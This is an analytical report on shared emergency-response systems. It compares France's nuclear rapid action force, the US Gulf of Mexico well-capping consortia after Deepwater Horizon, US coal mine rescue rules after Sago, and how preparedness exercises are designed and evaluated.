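EDF's nuclear rapid action force (FARN) has about 300 staff, with 25 at headquarters and 70 at each of four regional bases, at the working nuclear plants of Civaux, Paluel, Dampierre and Bugey. Its basic unit is a 14-person "column" with a leader, six reactor operations staff and seven equipment and logistics staff. EDF (2018) states that each base keeps one column on one-hour call at all times.

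The operations staff support the plant's own shift and then relieve it. The need for this was plain at Fukushima, where some workers who had lost their homes and families kept working, sleeping on the floor and living on biscuits and noodles. FARN also brings enough supplies to sustain itself for 72 hours, so it doesn't use up the plant's food and fuel.

ASN's *Lettre de suite de l'inspection des 16 et 21 octobre 2024* (2024), an inspection letter from the French nuclear regulator, gives the legal time limits. FARN must begin work on the site within 12 hours of mobilisation and be able to relieve the shift or put emergency equipment into operation within 24 hours. These limits cover work at the plant, while the American target covers only delivery, although French distances are also much shorter. EDF's planning matches the 24-hour limit because it assumes that an extreme event could isolate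 a site for that long, according to IRSN (2018), then the regulator's technical adviser.

Other French choices resemble the American ones. EDF (2013) planned a rear base 20 to 30 km from the damaged plant and "plug & play" connections inside the plant. FARN's 100-kilowatt generator weighs 3.5 tonnes, just under the US limit. FARN also carries air compressors, which workers at Fukushima lacked when they needed to open the vent valves. The plant has to ask for help, the crisis director of EDF's nuclear production division decides whether to send it, and the plant's director stays in charge of the reactor.

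Basing the teams at nuclear plants lets their members work on reactors between emergencies, but an accident at a host plant could also disable the team's base. Having four bases reduces this risk, and EDF's staffing rules allow for one column being unavailable. The force started work in January 2013. According to EDF's *Equipements de protection pour les intervenants* (2023), it could not help the most demanding site until January 2016.

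### What the two systems cost

Published cost figures for the US centres conflict. In 2012 the Nuclear Energy Institute wrote that all operators would share a start-up cost of about $40 million and an average annual cost of about $4 million, apparently in total for both centres. In 2014 it put the start-up cost at about $40 million "for each facility", with operating costs of about $4 million a year. World Nuclear News gave both figures for the Phoenix centre alone and expected similar costs for the Memphis centre.

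The later reading, that the two centres cost about $80 million in total to set up, is very probably right. Fox 5 DC reported that the industry had spent $70 million on equipment for them, which is too much for a $40 million total. The 2012 release also came two years before either centre opened. The best estimate of the running cost is $8 million a year, but it has less support because nobody has published a separate check on it, and World Nuclear News may have relied on the institute. Spread over the 100 reactors of the time, the running cost is about $80,000 per reactor per year. These figures exclude the portable equipment that each plant bought for itself.

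The French force costs far more to run. *EDF presents its rapid nuclear intervention force at the Civaux plant* (2012), an article in a French nuclear industry journal, put the investment at €250 million and the operating cost at €50 million to €100 million a year. The Connexion's *Fast reaction team for nuclear plants* gave €200 million for the force. These figures date from the force's early days, so they are weaker evidence than an account of actual spending. Divided among the 58 reactors France had at the time, the estimated annual cost is €0.9 million to €1.7 million per reactor, more than ten times the American figure.

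Most of the cost difference probably comes from staffing. FARN's staff were to spend two weeks in every five training and the rest working at nuclear plants. SAFER's field technicians normally service plants around the country, and when a call comes, SAFER assembles a team from those close enough. A cheaper system like SAFER depends more on the damaged plant's own staff being fit to operate the equipment that arrives.

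### Inspections and real use

FARN has worked in real disasters, though none involved a reactor. EDF called Hurricane Irma, which struck the Caribbean in 2017, the force's first full-scale test. In *Cyclone Chido*, EDF announced that it had activated FARN to set up living quarters for the people repairing the electricity network after the cyclone hit the French territory of Mayotte in December 2024. Ten FARN members were still working there on 4 January 2025, according to EDF. These missions tested the call-out and the ability to live in a damaged area, but not the ability to connect a pump to a reactor. The evidence for the US centres comes from demonstrations, audits and inspections. PEICo hires an outside consultant to lead a yearly audit, and a team from the utilities audits it every three years.

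ASN inspectors checked particular items at FARN in October 2024. They judged that the organisation performed well overall, but found that the national base and all four regional bases had no containers for carrying fuel to a flooded plant, because all of them were away for repair. Crews had damaged the containers by filling them with water in training. EDF's weekly readiness reviews did not reveal this because the software used for them did not list the containers.

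Staff regularly unrolled the hoses to check their length but did not do the annual pressure tests that the maintenance programme called for. On several test sheets, staff had crossed out the required battery voltage and written in another value. EDF said the printed values were wrong for the equipment, but the sheets contained no analysis to support the change. Such faults are typical of idle equipment, which needs proof tests to reveal them.

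Staffing was also tight. Gravelines, with six reactors, is the largest site FARN covers. If one column could not take part in a response there, FARN would need eight operations managers on call across its bases. It had that many in only two of the eight weeks before the inspection. Throughout those weeks, it had enough managers for every other site, and for Gravelines if all the columns could travel.

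These gaps matter more than they would have in 2013, because EDF now relies on FARN in the safety case for some reactors, which is its argument to the regulator that they are safe to run. After Fukushima, EDF began adding last-resort cooling systems for the reactor building and the fuel pool, which need FARN's mobile equipment to work fully. Operators must begin shutting the reactor down within seven days if the cooling function is unavailable at the plant, but EDF's rules gave FARN a month to restore its contribution to the same function. ASN found this inconsistent and told EDF to align the two deadlines.

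## Well-capping equipment shared by competing oil companies

Oil companies in the Gulf of Mexico compete for leases and rigs, but they jointly pay for the equipment that would shut one another's wells after a blowout, an uncontrolled escape of oil and gas. They began this after the Deepwater Horizon accident of 2010, when BP had to develop such equipment while its well was flowing. A well does damage for as long as it flows, so even a late response prevents some harm, unlike a submarine rescue that arrives after the crew has run out of breathable air.

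### Building the tool during the emergency

BP's Macondo well, under about 5,000 feet (1,500 metres) of water, blew out on 20 April 2010. The drilling rig above it, the Deepwater Horizon, caught fire, then sank two days later. The blowout preventer on the wellhead was a 53-foot (16-metre) stack of closing devices called rams. The only ram that could cut through the drill pipe and seal the well completely failed to do so.

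According to *Stopping the Spill*, a draft staff paper from the US National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, BP had only one proven way to stop the flow of oil in deep water apart from closing the blowout preventer. It could drill a relief well to meet the first well far below the seabed and plug it there, which takes months.

| Dates in 2010 | What BP tried | Result |
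|---|---|---|
| 21 April to 5 May | Close the preventer with remotely operated vehicles | Oil kept flowing |
| From 2 May | Drill a relief well | Plugged the well in September |
| 6 to 7 May | Lower a 98-ton dome over the larger leak | Icy crystals of gas and water clogged it |
| From 16 May | Push a tube into the broken pipe | Collected about 22,000 barrels in nine days |
| 26 to 28 May | Pump in heavy mud, later with rubber and golf balls | Oil kept flowing |
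| From 3 June | Fit a loose cap connected to a ship | Collected nearly 15,000 barrels a day |
| From 16 June | Draw oil through a side line to another vessel | Burned up to 10,000 barrels a day |
| 10 to 15 July | Bolt on a capping stack and close it | Stopped the flow |

Responders wasted much of this effort because they lacked information. The rig's owner, Transocean, had changed the preventer's plumbing without properly recording it, and nearly ten days passed before anyone realised that engineers were sending hydraulic pressure to the wrong ram. Until 27 May, the government officially estimated the flow at 5,000 barrels a day, but it later put the flow in early May at about 60,000. BP's vice-president of engineering recalled that pumping mud was unlikely to work above 15,000 barrels a day, so the attempt probably had little chance of success.

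A lack of hardware explains only part of the delay in capping the well. BP had discussed a tight-fitting cap within a week of the blowout. But after pumping mud into the well failed to stop the flow, BP suspected that the blowout had opened the pressure-relief points in one of the well's steel linings. If so, closing the well at the top could push oil sideways into the rock and up through the seabed, where it would be hard to contain. BP and the government therefore set capping aside and concentrated on collecting oil, and serious planning for the capping stack began only in mid-June.

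The installation took three days. Workers had rehearsed the whole operation on land and practised removing bolts from a piece of pipe on the seabed. After more analysis and a repair, they closed the stack on 15 July, which stopped the oil after 87 days. The pressure rose to just over 6,600 pounds per square inch (psi). Under rules agreed before the test, a reading below 6,000 meant probable major damage and one above 7,500 meant a low risk of a leak. The government's scientific advisers wanted to reopen the well that evening, but the rules allowed the test to continue for 24 hours if the reading fell in between. Overnight, Paul Hsieh of the US Geological Survey modelled the reservoir from a phone photograph of the pressure curve and showed that the pressure was possible without a leak, and the stack stayed shut.

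A capping stack stored in a warehouse might have prevented most of the 87 days of flow, but not all, because BP would still have had to judge whether the well could hold the pressure. The government estimated that 4.9 million barrels escaped, or about 56,000 a day. At that rate, closing the well on day 14 would have prevented about 4.1 million barrels from escaping. BP argued that the official total was 20 to 50% too high, but even half that reduction would be about two million barrels.

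BP was also unusually able to improvise. One contractor told the National Commission's staff that when BP couldn't get priority at a machine shop, it bought the shop. Shell, Exxon, Chevron and other rivals helped BP. The staff doubted that smaller operators had such resources, and suggested that those operators could show their readiness through bonds, insurance or membership of an industry consortium. The government could hardly have done the work itself. When senior officials asked two of its offshore regulators what they would do if the government took over, both said they would hire a major oil company.

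### How crews cap a well

A capping stack is in effect a smaller blowout preventer that crews add on top of the failed one. The Marine Well Containment Company (MWCC), one of two consortia formed after the accident, built its first stack to hold 15,000 psi. The stack weighs 100 tons and stands about 30 feet (9 metres) tall with its lifting gear, according to *The evolution and advancement of the capping stack* by Miller, who was then MWCC's chief technology officer. Companies use different wellheads, so the stack comes with adapters. MWCC also has a 50-ton stack for wells close together under a floating platform.

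The other consortium, HWCG, outlines the response in HWCG's *Response approach*. Together with the accounts of Macondo and the later drills, it gives this sequence:

1. The operator calls an emergency line. The consortium alerts its members and starts moving equipment within 24 hours, while technicians inspect and test the stack on shore.
2. Remotely operated vehicles survey the well, and crews clear any wreckage that blocks access. If the Environmental Protection Agency approves, they may also inject chemicals at the leak to disperse the oil.
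3. A ship carries the stack out and lowers it on a wire, a method that could be much faster than lowering it on drill pipe, as BP did.
4. The crew lands the stack and locks it to the well with its valves open, so that oil passes through it.
5. They close the valves and watch the pressure. If the well holds, engineers ask the regulator to approve a plan for plugging it permanently.

If the well cannot hold the pressure, the crew leaves the stack partly open and pipes the oil to ships while a rig drills a relief well. HWCG says it can handle 130,000 barrels of fluid a day, and MWCC planned for 100,000. Both figures are well above the flow at Macondo, where BP repeatedly brought too little capacity to collect the oil.

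### Two ways of sharing

ExxonMobil, Chevron, Shell and ConocoPhillips committed to a shared containment system on 21 July 2010, six days after BP closed its well. They set up the Marine Well Containment Company (MWCC) in December and had interim equipment ready the following February, according to its chief executive's slides for a government advisory committee (Massey, 2011, *Marine Well Containment Company*). By the end of March it had ten members with equal shares and votes, and an investment of over $1 billion. Split equally, that would be about $100 million each. A company that drills one deep well every few years would find this hard to justify, so MWCC, a not-for-profit company, also sells non-members access for individual wells.

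HWCG serves mainly independents, oil producers smaller than the majors. According to Bitto (2017) in *Offshore in Depth*, it had 16 members in 2017 and aimed to cap a well anywhere in the Gulf within two weeks of an accident. Its members own less equipment and rely more on each other. Under a mutual aid agreement, each must lend technical experts to a member with a blowout, so a small company can draw on a much larger engineering staff than its own.

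The consortia also differ in their ships. MWCC's members paid for two dedicated vessels, converted tankers that can each store up to 700,000 barrels. HWCG has contracts for vessels that work in the Gulf every day, including the *Q4000*, which burned oil from Macondo in 2010. HWCG considers this daily use an advantage, although a ship may be on another job when it is needed for an emergency. Capping stacks have no daily work, so neither consortium can hire them this way, and both keep their own.

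Competing oil companies that agree to help each other still have reasons to hold back. According to the National Commission's staff, competitors on the government's conference calls about Macondo worried about their legal position and rarely saw confidential data, which may have made their advice more cautious and less useful. Consortia can settle confidentiality in advance, and HWCG requires prospective members to sign a confidentiality agreement, but consortia cannot settle liability on their own. HWCG says the existing legal protection for responders proved inadequate after Macondo and wants the law strengthened.

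Most of the industry now belongs to one group or the other. MWCC's nine members do roughly 70% of the drilling in the deepwater Gulf, according to Offshore Engineer's *MWCC Partners with W-Industries On A Multi-Million Dollar Project*. HWCG says its members do about half of current offshore drilling in the Gulf. The two figures add up to more than 100%, perhaps because HWCG also counts companies that only co-own wells, or because the groups measure different kinds of drilling.

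### Why the rivals keep paying

An oil company could reasonably expect its competitors to lend it a capping stack, since BP's rivals helped in 2010 and a long spill is bad for every company that wants to drill. But a company that expects this has little reason to help buy a stack. Economists call this free riding, and if enough companies do it, nobody buys one.

The US government blocked this route in October 2010. It now requires an operator seeking a deepwater permit to show "enforceable obligations" that guarantee prompt access to containment equipment, according to the Department of the Interior's *Salazar Directs Deepwater Oil and Gas Containment Exercise* (2012). An operator can meet this requirement through a contract with a consortium, but not by relying on a rival's goodwill. Each operator describes its arrangements in a plan called a Regional Containment Demonstration. A company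 that refuses to pay therefore loses the right to drill, whether or not a well ever blows out. By the end of August 2013, regulators had approved 119 permits that cited MWCC's system, according to Miller.

The four founders committed to MWCC three months before the rule was issued, so the rule did not create it. They may have expected a rule, or wanted to persuade the government that deepwater drilling could continue. Regulation probably matters more for keeping MWCC going, because companies still need permits as the memory of Macondo fades.

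Non-members can still free ride to some extent by paying for access for a single well, because the members finance the equipment through the years when nobody else wants it. If MWCC charged too little for single-well access, its members would have a reason to leave and pay by the well instead. An excessive fee could let the majors use the stack to keep smaller competitors out of the Gulf, but HWCG limits that power because a small operator can go there instead.

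The permit rule also does little to stop the members from jointly cutting maintenance spending. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which regulates offshore drilling, therefore inspects the equipment, observes pressure tests every year and sometimes orders companies to actually deploy a stack.

### The deployment drills

BSEE ordered the first of these drills on 24 July 2012. It told MWCC and Shell to take a capping stack from storage near Houston to a site nearly 200 miles (320 km) from shore. The crew lowered the stack through 6,900 feet (2,100 metres) of water onto a simulated wellhead, connected it and raised the pressure to 10,000 psi. Maritime Professional's *Deepwater Well Containment Tested in Gulf of Mexico* (2012) reported on 31 July that the stack had passed.

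BSEE reported one notable problem, with the mats meant to support the hydraulic fluid supply equipment on the soft seabed. The fluid closes the stack, so the fault could have mattered in a real response, but the crew worked around it. BSEE called the drill unannounced, but the Department of the Interior had said publicly in May that MWCC would carry it out that summer, so only the date can have been a surprise.

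BSEE has since ordered at least three more deployments:

| Start | Operator and consortium | Water depth | Test pressure | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 July 2012 | Shell, MWCC | 6,900 ft | 10,000 psi | About a week |
| 30 April 2013 | Noble Energy, HWCG | 5,047 ft | 8,400 psi | Under a week |
| 7 May 2023 | Beacon Offshore Energy, HWCG | About 6,000 ft | 12,500 psi | 3 days 16 hours |
| 19 May 2023 | Chevron, MWCC | Over 6,200 ft | 12,500 psi | 4 days 14 hours |

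The third drill took place ten years after the second. BSEE (2023) explained that experienced people had left both industry and government since 2012 and that the consortia had changed their equipment and procedures. Hartley's *Chevron's successful deployment of a capping stack in the Gulf of Mexico* reports that the wellhead in the Chevron drill was more than 500 miles (800 km) from MWCC's shore base, so the short duration did not depend on a nearby site.

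The drills are strong evidence that crews can move a stack and connect it in deep water within a week. Every test pressure exceeded the 6,920 psi that Macondo had reached by late July 2010. But the simulated wells had no oil and gas flowing out and no sunken rig on top, and nobody had to decide whether a damaged well could withstand being closed. In 2010 such decisions took weeks. After a deployment like those of 2023, HWCG's two-week goal would leave nine or ten days to deal with these problems. It is plausible but unproven that this would be enough time.

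The 2023 deployments appear to be the latest of their kind in the Gulf. In May 2026 BSEE wrote that it still runs both unannounced drills and scheduled exercises and compiles a report after each one. HWCG continues to hold a large annual exercise. In 2017 more than 250 people spent two days in a Houston hotel working through a simulated blowout, which gave managers good practice but did not test any valves.

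### When two wells need the same stack

Sharing works only if members rarely need the equipment at the same time. Suppose that ten operators share one stack, that each has a 1% chance of a blowout in any year, and that a response occupies the stack for 90 days. These figures are invented, but 90 days is not excessive even if the oil stops in two weeks, because the stack has to stay on the well until engineers plug it. While one member is using the stack, each of the other nine has a chance of about 0.25% of a blowout. The chance that at least one of them needs it too is

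1 − (1 − 0.01 × 90/365)⁹ ≈ 0.022,

or about 2%. The group has nearly a 10% chance of a first blowout in any year, so a clash would happen roughly once in 500 years. The ten companies can buy one stack instead of ten and lose very little protection. With a second stack, the chance of a shortage during a response falls to about 0.02%.

This calculation assumes that blowouts at different members are independent, but they are not when companies share equipment, contractors or weather. BSEE's *Deepwater Activity Weekly Report* (2026) lists at least seven companies working on wells on 10 February. Four of them, BP, Shell, Chevron and Beacon, were using drillships owned by Transocean. If a contractor made the same maintenance error on several ships, or a manufacturer supplied them with the same faulty part, several wells could lose their protection against blowouts at once.

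Suppose that one response in five begins with a shared fault of this kind, and that the fault gives each of the other nine members a 10% chance of a blowout within the same 90 days. The chance that a second member needs the stack is then 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 61%, when there is a shared fault. The average over all responses rises from 2% to about 14%. A second stack also helps much less. The chance that two or more of the other members have blowouts, leaving a shortage even with two stacks, is now about 4.5% over all responses, about 200 times the chance with independent accidents.

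A hurricane could both damage wells and delay the capping stack. HWCG expects its Houston warehouse to stay dry in a direct hit from a category 4 storm, but a ship still has to leave port and work in calm enough water. According to BSEE, the Gulf coast has five capping stacks for meeting the permit requirement. Keeping them in more than one port reduces the risk of delay. Nuclear planners went further and sized their shared stock for a single event that strikes four reactors.

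If the first blowout reveals a shared fault, regulators can also stop work on similar wells until companies have checked them. This requires no more equipment, but the companies lose drilling time, and it comes too late for any well that has already blown out.

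## Trained teams: mine rescue

Crews in France's nuclear rapid action force train for two weeks in every five to keep their skills up. US coal mines use a cheaper system, in which most rescuers are volunteers with ordinary mining jobs who train for at least 96 hours a year, about 5% of a working year. They wear breathing apparatus to enter mines that a fire or explosion has filled with gas. Congress and the federal Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) tightened the rules for mine rescue teams after an explosion at the Sago Mine in West Virginia in 2006.

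### The Sago explosion

At 06:26 on 2 January 2006, methane exploded in a sealed-off part of the Sago Mine while 29 miners were underground. According to MSHA's investigation report, *Fatal Underground Coal Mine Explosion* (Gates, Phillips and colleagues, 2007), the blast destroyed all ten seals around the area and damaged the structures that direct fresh air through the mine. One miner soon died of carbon monoxide poisoning, and 16 got out. The other twelve tried to leave but could not, so they built a barricade to keep out the gas. EHS Today's *Triumph Turns to Tragedy at Sago Mine* reports that they were about 13,000 feet (4 km) inside, with breathing devices that held one hour of oxygen.

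Mine managers made the first rescue attempt. They went in and tried to restore airflow with temporary equipment, but could not clear the smoke and gas and had to leave. High levels of carbon monoxide and methane then delayed the trained teams. Carbon monoxide is poisonous and can be a sign of fire, which could have set off a second methane explosion.

The first team entered the mine at 17:25, 11 hours after the explosion, according to *Sago Mine Explosion*, a set of MSHA slides. Rescuers reached the barricade about 41 hours after the explosion, according to the Mine Safety Training Repository, a training website. Eleven of the twelve men behind it were dead. The teams had recovered all 12 bodies within 52 hours of the explosion, according to the United Mine Workers of America's *Report on the Sago Mine Disaster*.

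The teams brought out one man alive, Randal McCloy, on the morning of 4 January (MSHA's *Coal Mine Fatality* gives the date). They very probably saved his life. According to Global Energy Monitor's *Sago Mine*, air drawn through boreholes near the miners' last known position contained 1,300 parts per million of carbon monoxide, and anything above 200 is unsafe. An ordinary fire brigade would probably have lacked the training and equipment to work there.

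The search inside the mine took 30 of the 41 hours of this response. The teams advanced only about 430 feet (130 metres) an hour on average because they had to keep checking for explosive gas, water and unsafe roof. Travel to the mine mattered much less. MSHA's *Sago Mine Rescue* explains that the rule at the time allowed a rescue station to be up to two hours away by road. Halving that limit would have saved an hour at most, and probably nothing at Sago, where the teams had to wait for the gas levels to settle.

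### The rules since 2006

After Sago and other coal mine disasters in 2006, Congress passed the Mine Improvement and New Emergency Response Act (MINER Act) that June. It required mines to keep emergency supplies of breathable air for trapped miners, which gives rescuers more time to reach them, as supply pods do for the crew of a sunken submarine. It also ordered MSHA to write stricter rules for coal mine rescue teams. MSHA issued them in February 2008 and amended them in 2009 after the miners' union won a court case.

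The rules in force in August 2026 appear in the eCFR's *Mine Rescue Teams*, part of the government's online edition of its regulations. With some exceptions for small, remote mines and certain anthracite mines, every underground coal mine must have:

- two certified teams, each with five members and an alternate, available whenever miners are underground;
- a rescue station within one hour's travel by road, with 12 sets of breathing apparatus that each last at least four hours.

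Each team member must complete:

- an initial 20-hour course on the breathing apparatus;
- 96 hours of refresher training a year, with at least 8 hours in every two months;
- a session underground at least every six months;
- two hours of breathing from the apparatus every two months, and a session in real or simulated smoke once a year;
- two local rescue contests a year, which count towards the 96 hours.

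Members who miss more than 8 hours of training in a year cannot serve until they make up the time. A doctor examines each member annually, and a trained person inspects and tests the breathing apparatus at least every 30 days. The rules for metal and other non-coal mines are looser. They allow two hours' travel, require only 40 hours of refresher training and set no minimum number of contests.

The one-hour limit covers only the journey from the station to the mine, not the time members need to reach the station from wherever they are, which may be home or work. The rules require only that a team be able to arrive within a "reasonable time" after notification. They also suspend the availability requirement while a team is practising at a contest or helping another mine, which can briefly reduce cover.

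Many people in the industry opposed the limit, according to MSHA's *Mine Rescue Teams* (2008), which sets out the final rule and the reasons for it. They said that no rescue had ever been delayed by a team's late arrival, that mountain roads made the limit hard to meet, and that new stations would not find enough volunteers. The first objection fits what happened at Sago. But an hour could matter after an accident that leaves the air safe to enter, and MSHA could not change the limit because Congress had written it into the Act.

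### Mine-site and composite teams

Everyone on a mine-site team works at the mine the team protects. A composite team covers several mines, and each mine supplies one or two members. Operators can also hire a contract team or, in some states, use a team of state employees. MSHA calls a mine large if more than 36 people work underground.

| Type of team | Who serves on it | Training at each mine covered |
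|---|---|---|
| Mine-site | People who work at the mine | Once a year at a large mine, twice at a small one |
| Composite | At least two people from each large mine and one from each small one | Twice a year |
| Contract | People from another mine or an outside provider, with at least three years' recent experience in underground coal mines | Four times a year at a large mine, twice at a small one |
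| State-sponsored | State employees | Once a year at a large mine, twice at a small one |

At a large mine, at least one of the two teams must be a mine-site or composite team, so at least some of its members know the mine from their daily work. A composite team of six people can cover no more than three large mines, since each mine must supply two members. Operators complained that covering more would make the teams too big and costly to train.

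Rescuers who know the mine can find their way when smoke hides the signs and equipment. They need to know which tunnels bring in fresh air and which carry away foul air, where the roof is weak, and where the mine stores hoses and breathing devices. MSHA adds that decisions are faster when rescuers have already worked with the mine's managers. One commenter on the draft rule thought that knowing a mine well enough to do an ordinary job safely would not be enough for a rescue. MSHA nevertheless set no minimum length for the training visits and left operators to judge how much each person needs. Operators can therefore schedule more time at a complex mine than at a simple one, but they can also keep visits short to save money.

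Frequent visits also limit how many mines one team can cover. In 2009 Kentucky had 12 state teams, which protected 156 small mines and served as the second team for nine large ones. MSHA's 2008 rule let them train at each mine once a year. The court held that the MINER Act required two visits a year to small mines, and Kentucky's representatives told MSHA that the state could not afford that many visits. MSHA expected the mines to form 28 composite and contract teams instead, according to the Federal Register (2009). The new teams would know each mine better, but they would replace full-time state employees whose other duties included inspecting mines.

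### What the 2008 rule cost

MSHA estimated that the 2008 rule would cost mine operators $4.8 million a year in 2006 prices. This came to about $7,300 for each of the 653 underground coal mines, or 0.03% of their revenue. Training accounted for $2.7 million, the one-hour limit for $0.9 million, contests for $0.7 million, and training managers to take charge in an emergency for most of the rest. MSHA assumed that the industry would add 68 teams to the existing 145 and 28 stations to the existing 92. It did not estimate how many lives the rule would save.

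The $4.8 million covers only the additional cost of the new rule. The Federal Register estimated that a team's training and contests cost $24,500 a year, and that a station costs $141,500 to set up and $17,000 a year to run. At those prices, the whole system of 213 teams and 120 stations would cost roughly $7.3 million a year, excluding initial equipment. Mines keep the cost down by sharing teams. Each mine needs two teams, and the average team covers about six mines.

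### Contests and emergency response exercises

Mine rescue contests usually take place on a practice field or in a gymnasium. *Mine Emergency Response Development/Mine Rescue Contest*, a National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) study by Jansky, Alexander and colleagues, describes how they work. Each team responds to an imaginary emergency, such as a fire with miners missing. Its members put on breathing apparatus, explore the simulated mine and map what they find. A briefing officer keeps a second map at the fresh air base, where the team starts. The team and its briefing officer make every decision without outside help.

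Judges score whether the team solved the whole problem correctly, how long it took and how accurate both maps are. Team members also take a written test of ten multiple-choice questions. A local contest must have at least three teams, and the judges must give each one written feedback. If the judges find that a team lacks the minimum skills, MSHA audits the team's training and may withdraw its approval of the instructor.

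Timed contests under observation give teams some experience of making decisions under stress. MSHA also notes that teams that compete regularly have later performed successfully in real rescues. This is weak evidence that contests help, because MSHA did not compare these teams with teams that rarely competed.

A team can also do well in a contest by learning things of little use in a rescue. The written questions come word for word from a published list of 100 statements. According to Jansky and colleagues, before the MINER Act "competition teams" spent much of their training on contest rules, while "go teams" answered emergencies but seldom competed. In a real mine, rescuers who saw a fallen miner and no obvious danger would almost certainly go straight to him. Contest rules might prevent this, because they require a systematic search, a team check at least every 20 minutes and no more than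 25 feet (7.6 metres) between the first and last members.

Contests also leave out the command centre. In a real emergency, the mine operator drafts a response plan, MSHA approves it, and a command centre of company, government and union representatives directs the teams. A team has little freedom to act on its own, except to retreat from danger.

The alternative, a mine emergency response development exercise, originally trained the managers who run the command centre. It can be a tabletop exercise or a full-scale one that stops production across the mine. Since 2008, an operator has been able to count the exercise as a local contest if the teams wear breathing apparatus and judges evaluate them.

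NIOSH tried this combination three times. In April 2008, eight composite teams that had never competed in an official contest took part in an exercise over three days in a research mine near Pittsburgh. The scenario was a fire with three miners missing. The first team to go in explored and moved the fresh air base forward, the second put out the fire, and the third brought out the miners. Company, state, federal and union representatives ran the command centre.

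Six of the eight teams disliked the combined format. They thought the command centre wasted time, and the people in the centre thought the teams were slow. Half of those people admitted that they knew little about contest rules, and they had never trained together. The judges could not compare the teams fairly because each had a different task. But some of the frustration was useful practice. Participants acknowledged that the delays were more realistic than the fast pace of a contest. About 20 people in the command centre also gained experience directing teams in an actual mine.

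In 2009 six teams took part in a second exercise in Pennsylvania, and five took part in a third in West Virginia. This time each team faced the same or a similar problem, and members of another team ran the command centre. The judges could compare the teams more fairly, and team members learned why instructions take so long to arrive. NIOSH's researchers preferred this format as a contest, though they advised against using time to choose the winner. But the managers and officials who would run a real command centre got little or no practice.

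These findings rest on observation and participants' comments, and NIOSH did not test whether the exercises improved performance in later emergencies. The findings do show that the two formats train different people, so a mine that uses the 2009 format to meet the contest requirement would still need a separate exercise for its managers.

### How fast unused skills fade

Research on skill retention gives some guidance on how often to train. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined results from 53 articles. People lost almost nothing within a day of training, but after more than a year without practice their average performance had fallen by about 1.4 standard deviations. If scores are normally distributed, the average person then does worse than about 92% of people did just after training. Performance fell less on physical tasks than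 on mental ones.

Research in emergency medicine suggests a shorter interval. Yang, Yen and colleagues (2012) reviewed studies of health workers trained in advanced life support, the treatment of people whose hearts have stopped, and found that knowledge and skills declined within six months to a year. In this case, practical skills faded faster than knowledge.

Neither review studied mine rescue teams, so they cannot show that two months is the right interval for practice with breathing apparatus. They do suggest that a year is too long to go without practicing a difficult task. Yet the US rules require team members to wear their apparatus in smoke only once a year, and the person who takes charge of a mine emergency has to attend a course only once a year. That person practices less often than the rescuers, even though poor decisions at the start can delay every team.

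The 96-hour requirement came from an expert commission, which recommended 8 hours of training every month. MSHA adopted the annual total but kept its older minimum of 8 hours every two months, so only 48 of the 96 hours have to be spread over the year. A team could do the other 48 in a single week, which would be convenient but probably less effective than monthly practice. MSHA considered the older minimum enough to prevent "skills degradation", citing its own data and experience, but published no measurements of how quickly rescuers lose their skills.

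### The danger to rescuers

On 6 August 2007 part of the Crandall Canyon coal mine in Utah collapsed and trapped six miners. Rescuers dug towards them through the fallen coal while other crews drilled holes from the surface to look for signs of life. Ten days later, coal burst from the walls of the tunnel where the rescuers were working, killing three of them, including an MSHA inspector, and injuring six others. Officials stopped the digging, and nobody reached the trapped miners.

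Better training with breathing apparatus would not have prevented these deaths, because the danger came from unstable ground. The people in charge had to decide whether to keep digging when they didn't know if the six miners were alive. Suppose, with invented figures, that further digging has a 5% chance of bringing out all six, and that each of the nine rescuers in the tunnel has a 4% chance of being killed. Digging would then save 0.3 lives on average but kill 0.36 rescuers.

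Such probabilities are very uncertain during an emergency, and rescuers may willingly accept a risk that is too high by this calculation. Managers can still agree beforehand on the warning signs that would make them withdraw a team, such as rising gas levels or new movement in the walls. BP and the US government similarly set pressure limits before closing the capping stack at Macondo. At Sago, the teams waited 11 hours for safer air. The wait protected them against a second explosion, but it may have been too long for the miners behind the barricade to survive.

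## Exercises: how they are run and whether they work

Organisations run several kinds of exercise. The cheapest ones test only plans and decisions, while the most expensive also test whether people and equipment can carry them out. For example, managers can rehearse the decision to withdraw a mine rescue team by talking it through in an afternoon, but they need an exercise with people and radios to find out whether the order would reach the team underground.

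### What each kind of exercise can reveal

The US government's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* describes seven kinds of exercise. Four are based on discussion. Participants learn about a plan in a seminar, write one in a workshop, apply one to a scenario in a tabletop exercise, and explore the consequences of their own decisions in a game. In the other three (drills, functional exercises and full-scale exercises), they respond in real time.

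| Exercise | What participants do | What it can reveal | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop | Discuss a scenario with a facilitator | Gaps in the plan, confusion about who decides | Whether people and equipment can do what the plan assumes |
| Game | Make decisions under set rules, often in teams | How one decision limits later ones | Anything the rules leave out |
| Drill | Carry out a single task, such as starting a pump | Whether a crew can meet a standard | Handovers between crews and organisations |
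| Functional | Run command centres in real time while others simulate the movement of equipment | Slow decisions, lost messages, overloaded staff | Transport and equipment |
| Full-scale | Send people and equipment to a simulated accident | Faults anywhere from the alarm to the scene | Real danger and, usually, surprise |

A tabletop exercise suits a new plan because participants can cover several days of an emergency in a few hours. But if a manager says a pump will go by road, the exercise doesn't test whether traffic would delay it. HSEEP also advises reminding participants that they are in a "no-fault environment". This may help people admit that they don't understand the plan, but it also means nobody can fail the exercise.

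A functional exercise puts managers under time pressure. Controllers, the people who run the exercise, telephone them posing as organisations that are not taking part. This can reveal that a command centre takes three hours to make a decision that should take 30 minutes under the plan. A full-scale exercise is needed to find physical problems, such as a lorry that is too tall for a bridge on its route.

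Full-scale exercises cost the most, so organisations hold them least often. According to Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020) in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises in the response to a mass casualty terrorist incident*, English hospitals had to test communications every six months and hold a tabletop exercise every year. Every three years they also had to hold a live exercise and a command post exercise, a kind of functional exercise.

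### One exercise from start to finish

Planners begin with an objective that participants can clearly meet or miss. In HSEEP's example, the staff of an imaginary Central City must send a public alert within 15 minutes of learning about a chemical spill. The planners then write a scenario that gives the staff a reason to send the alert.

They also write a timeline of the messages that controllers will send, called injects, and the actions they expect in response. Suppose a controller posing as a lorry driver reports the spill at 10:00, and the planners expect the duty officer to start preparing the alert by 10:05. If she hasn't done so by 10:10, a controller sends a "contingency inject", perhaps a call from a worried resident, to give her another chance. Participants may know the date and see the objectives beforehand, but they don't see the scenario, so the events can still surprise them.

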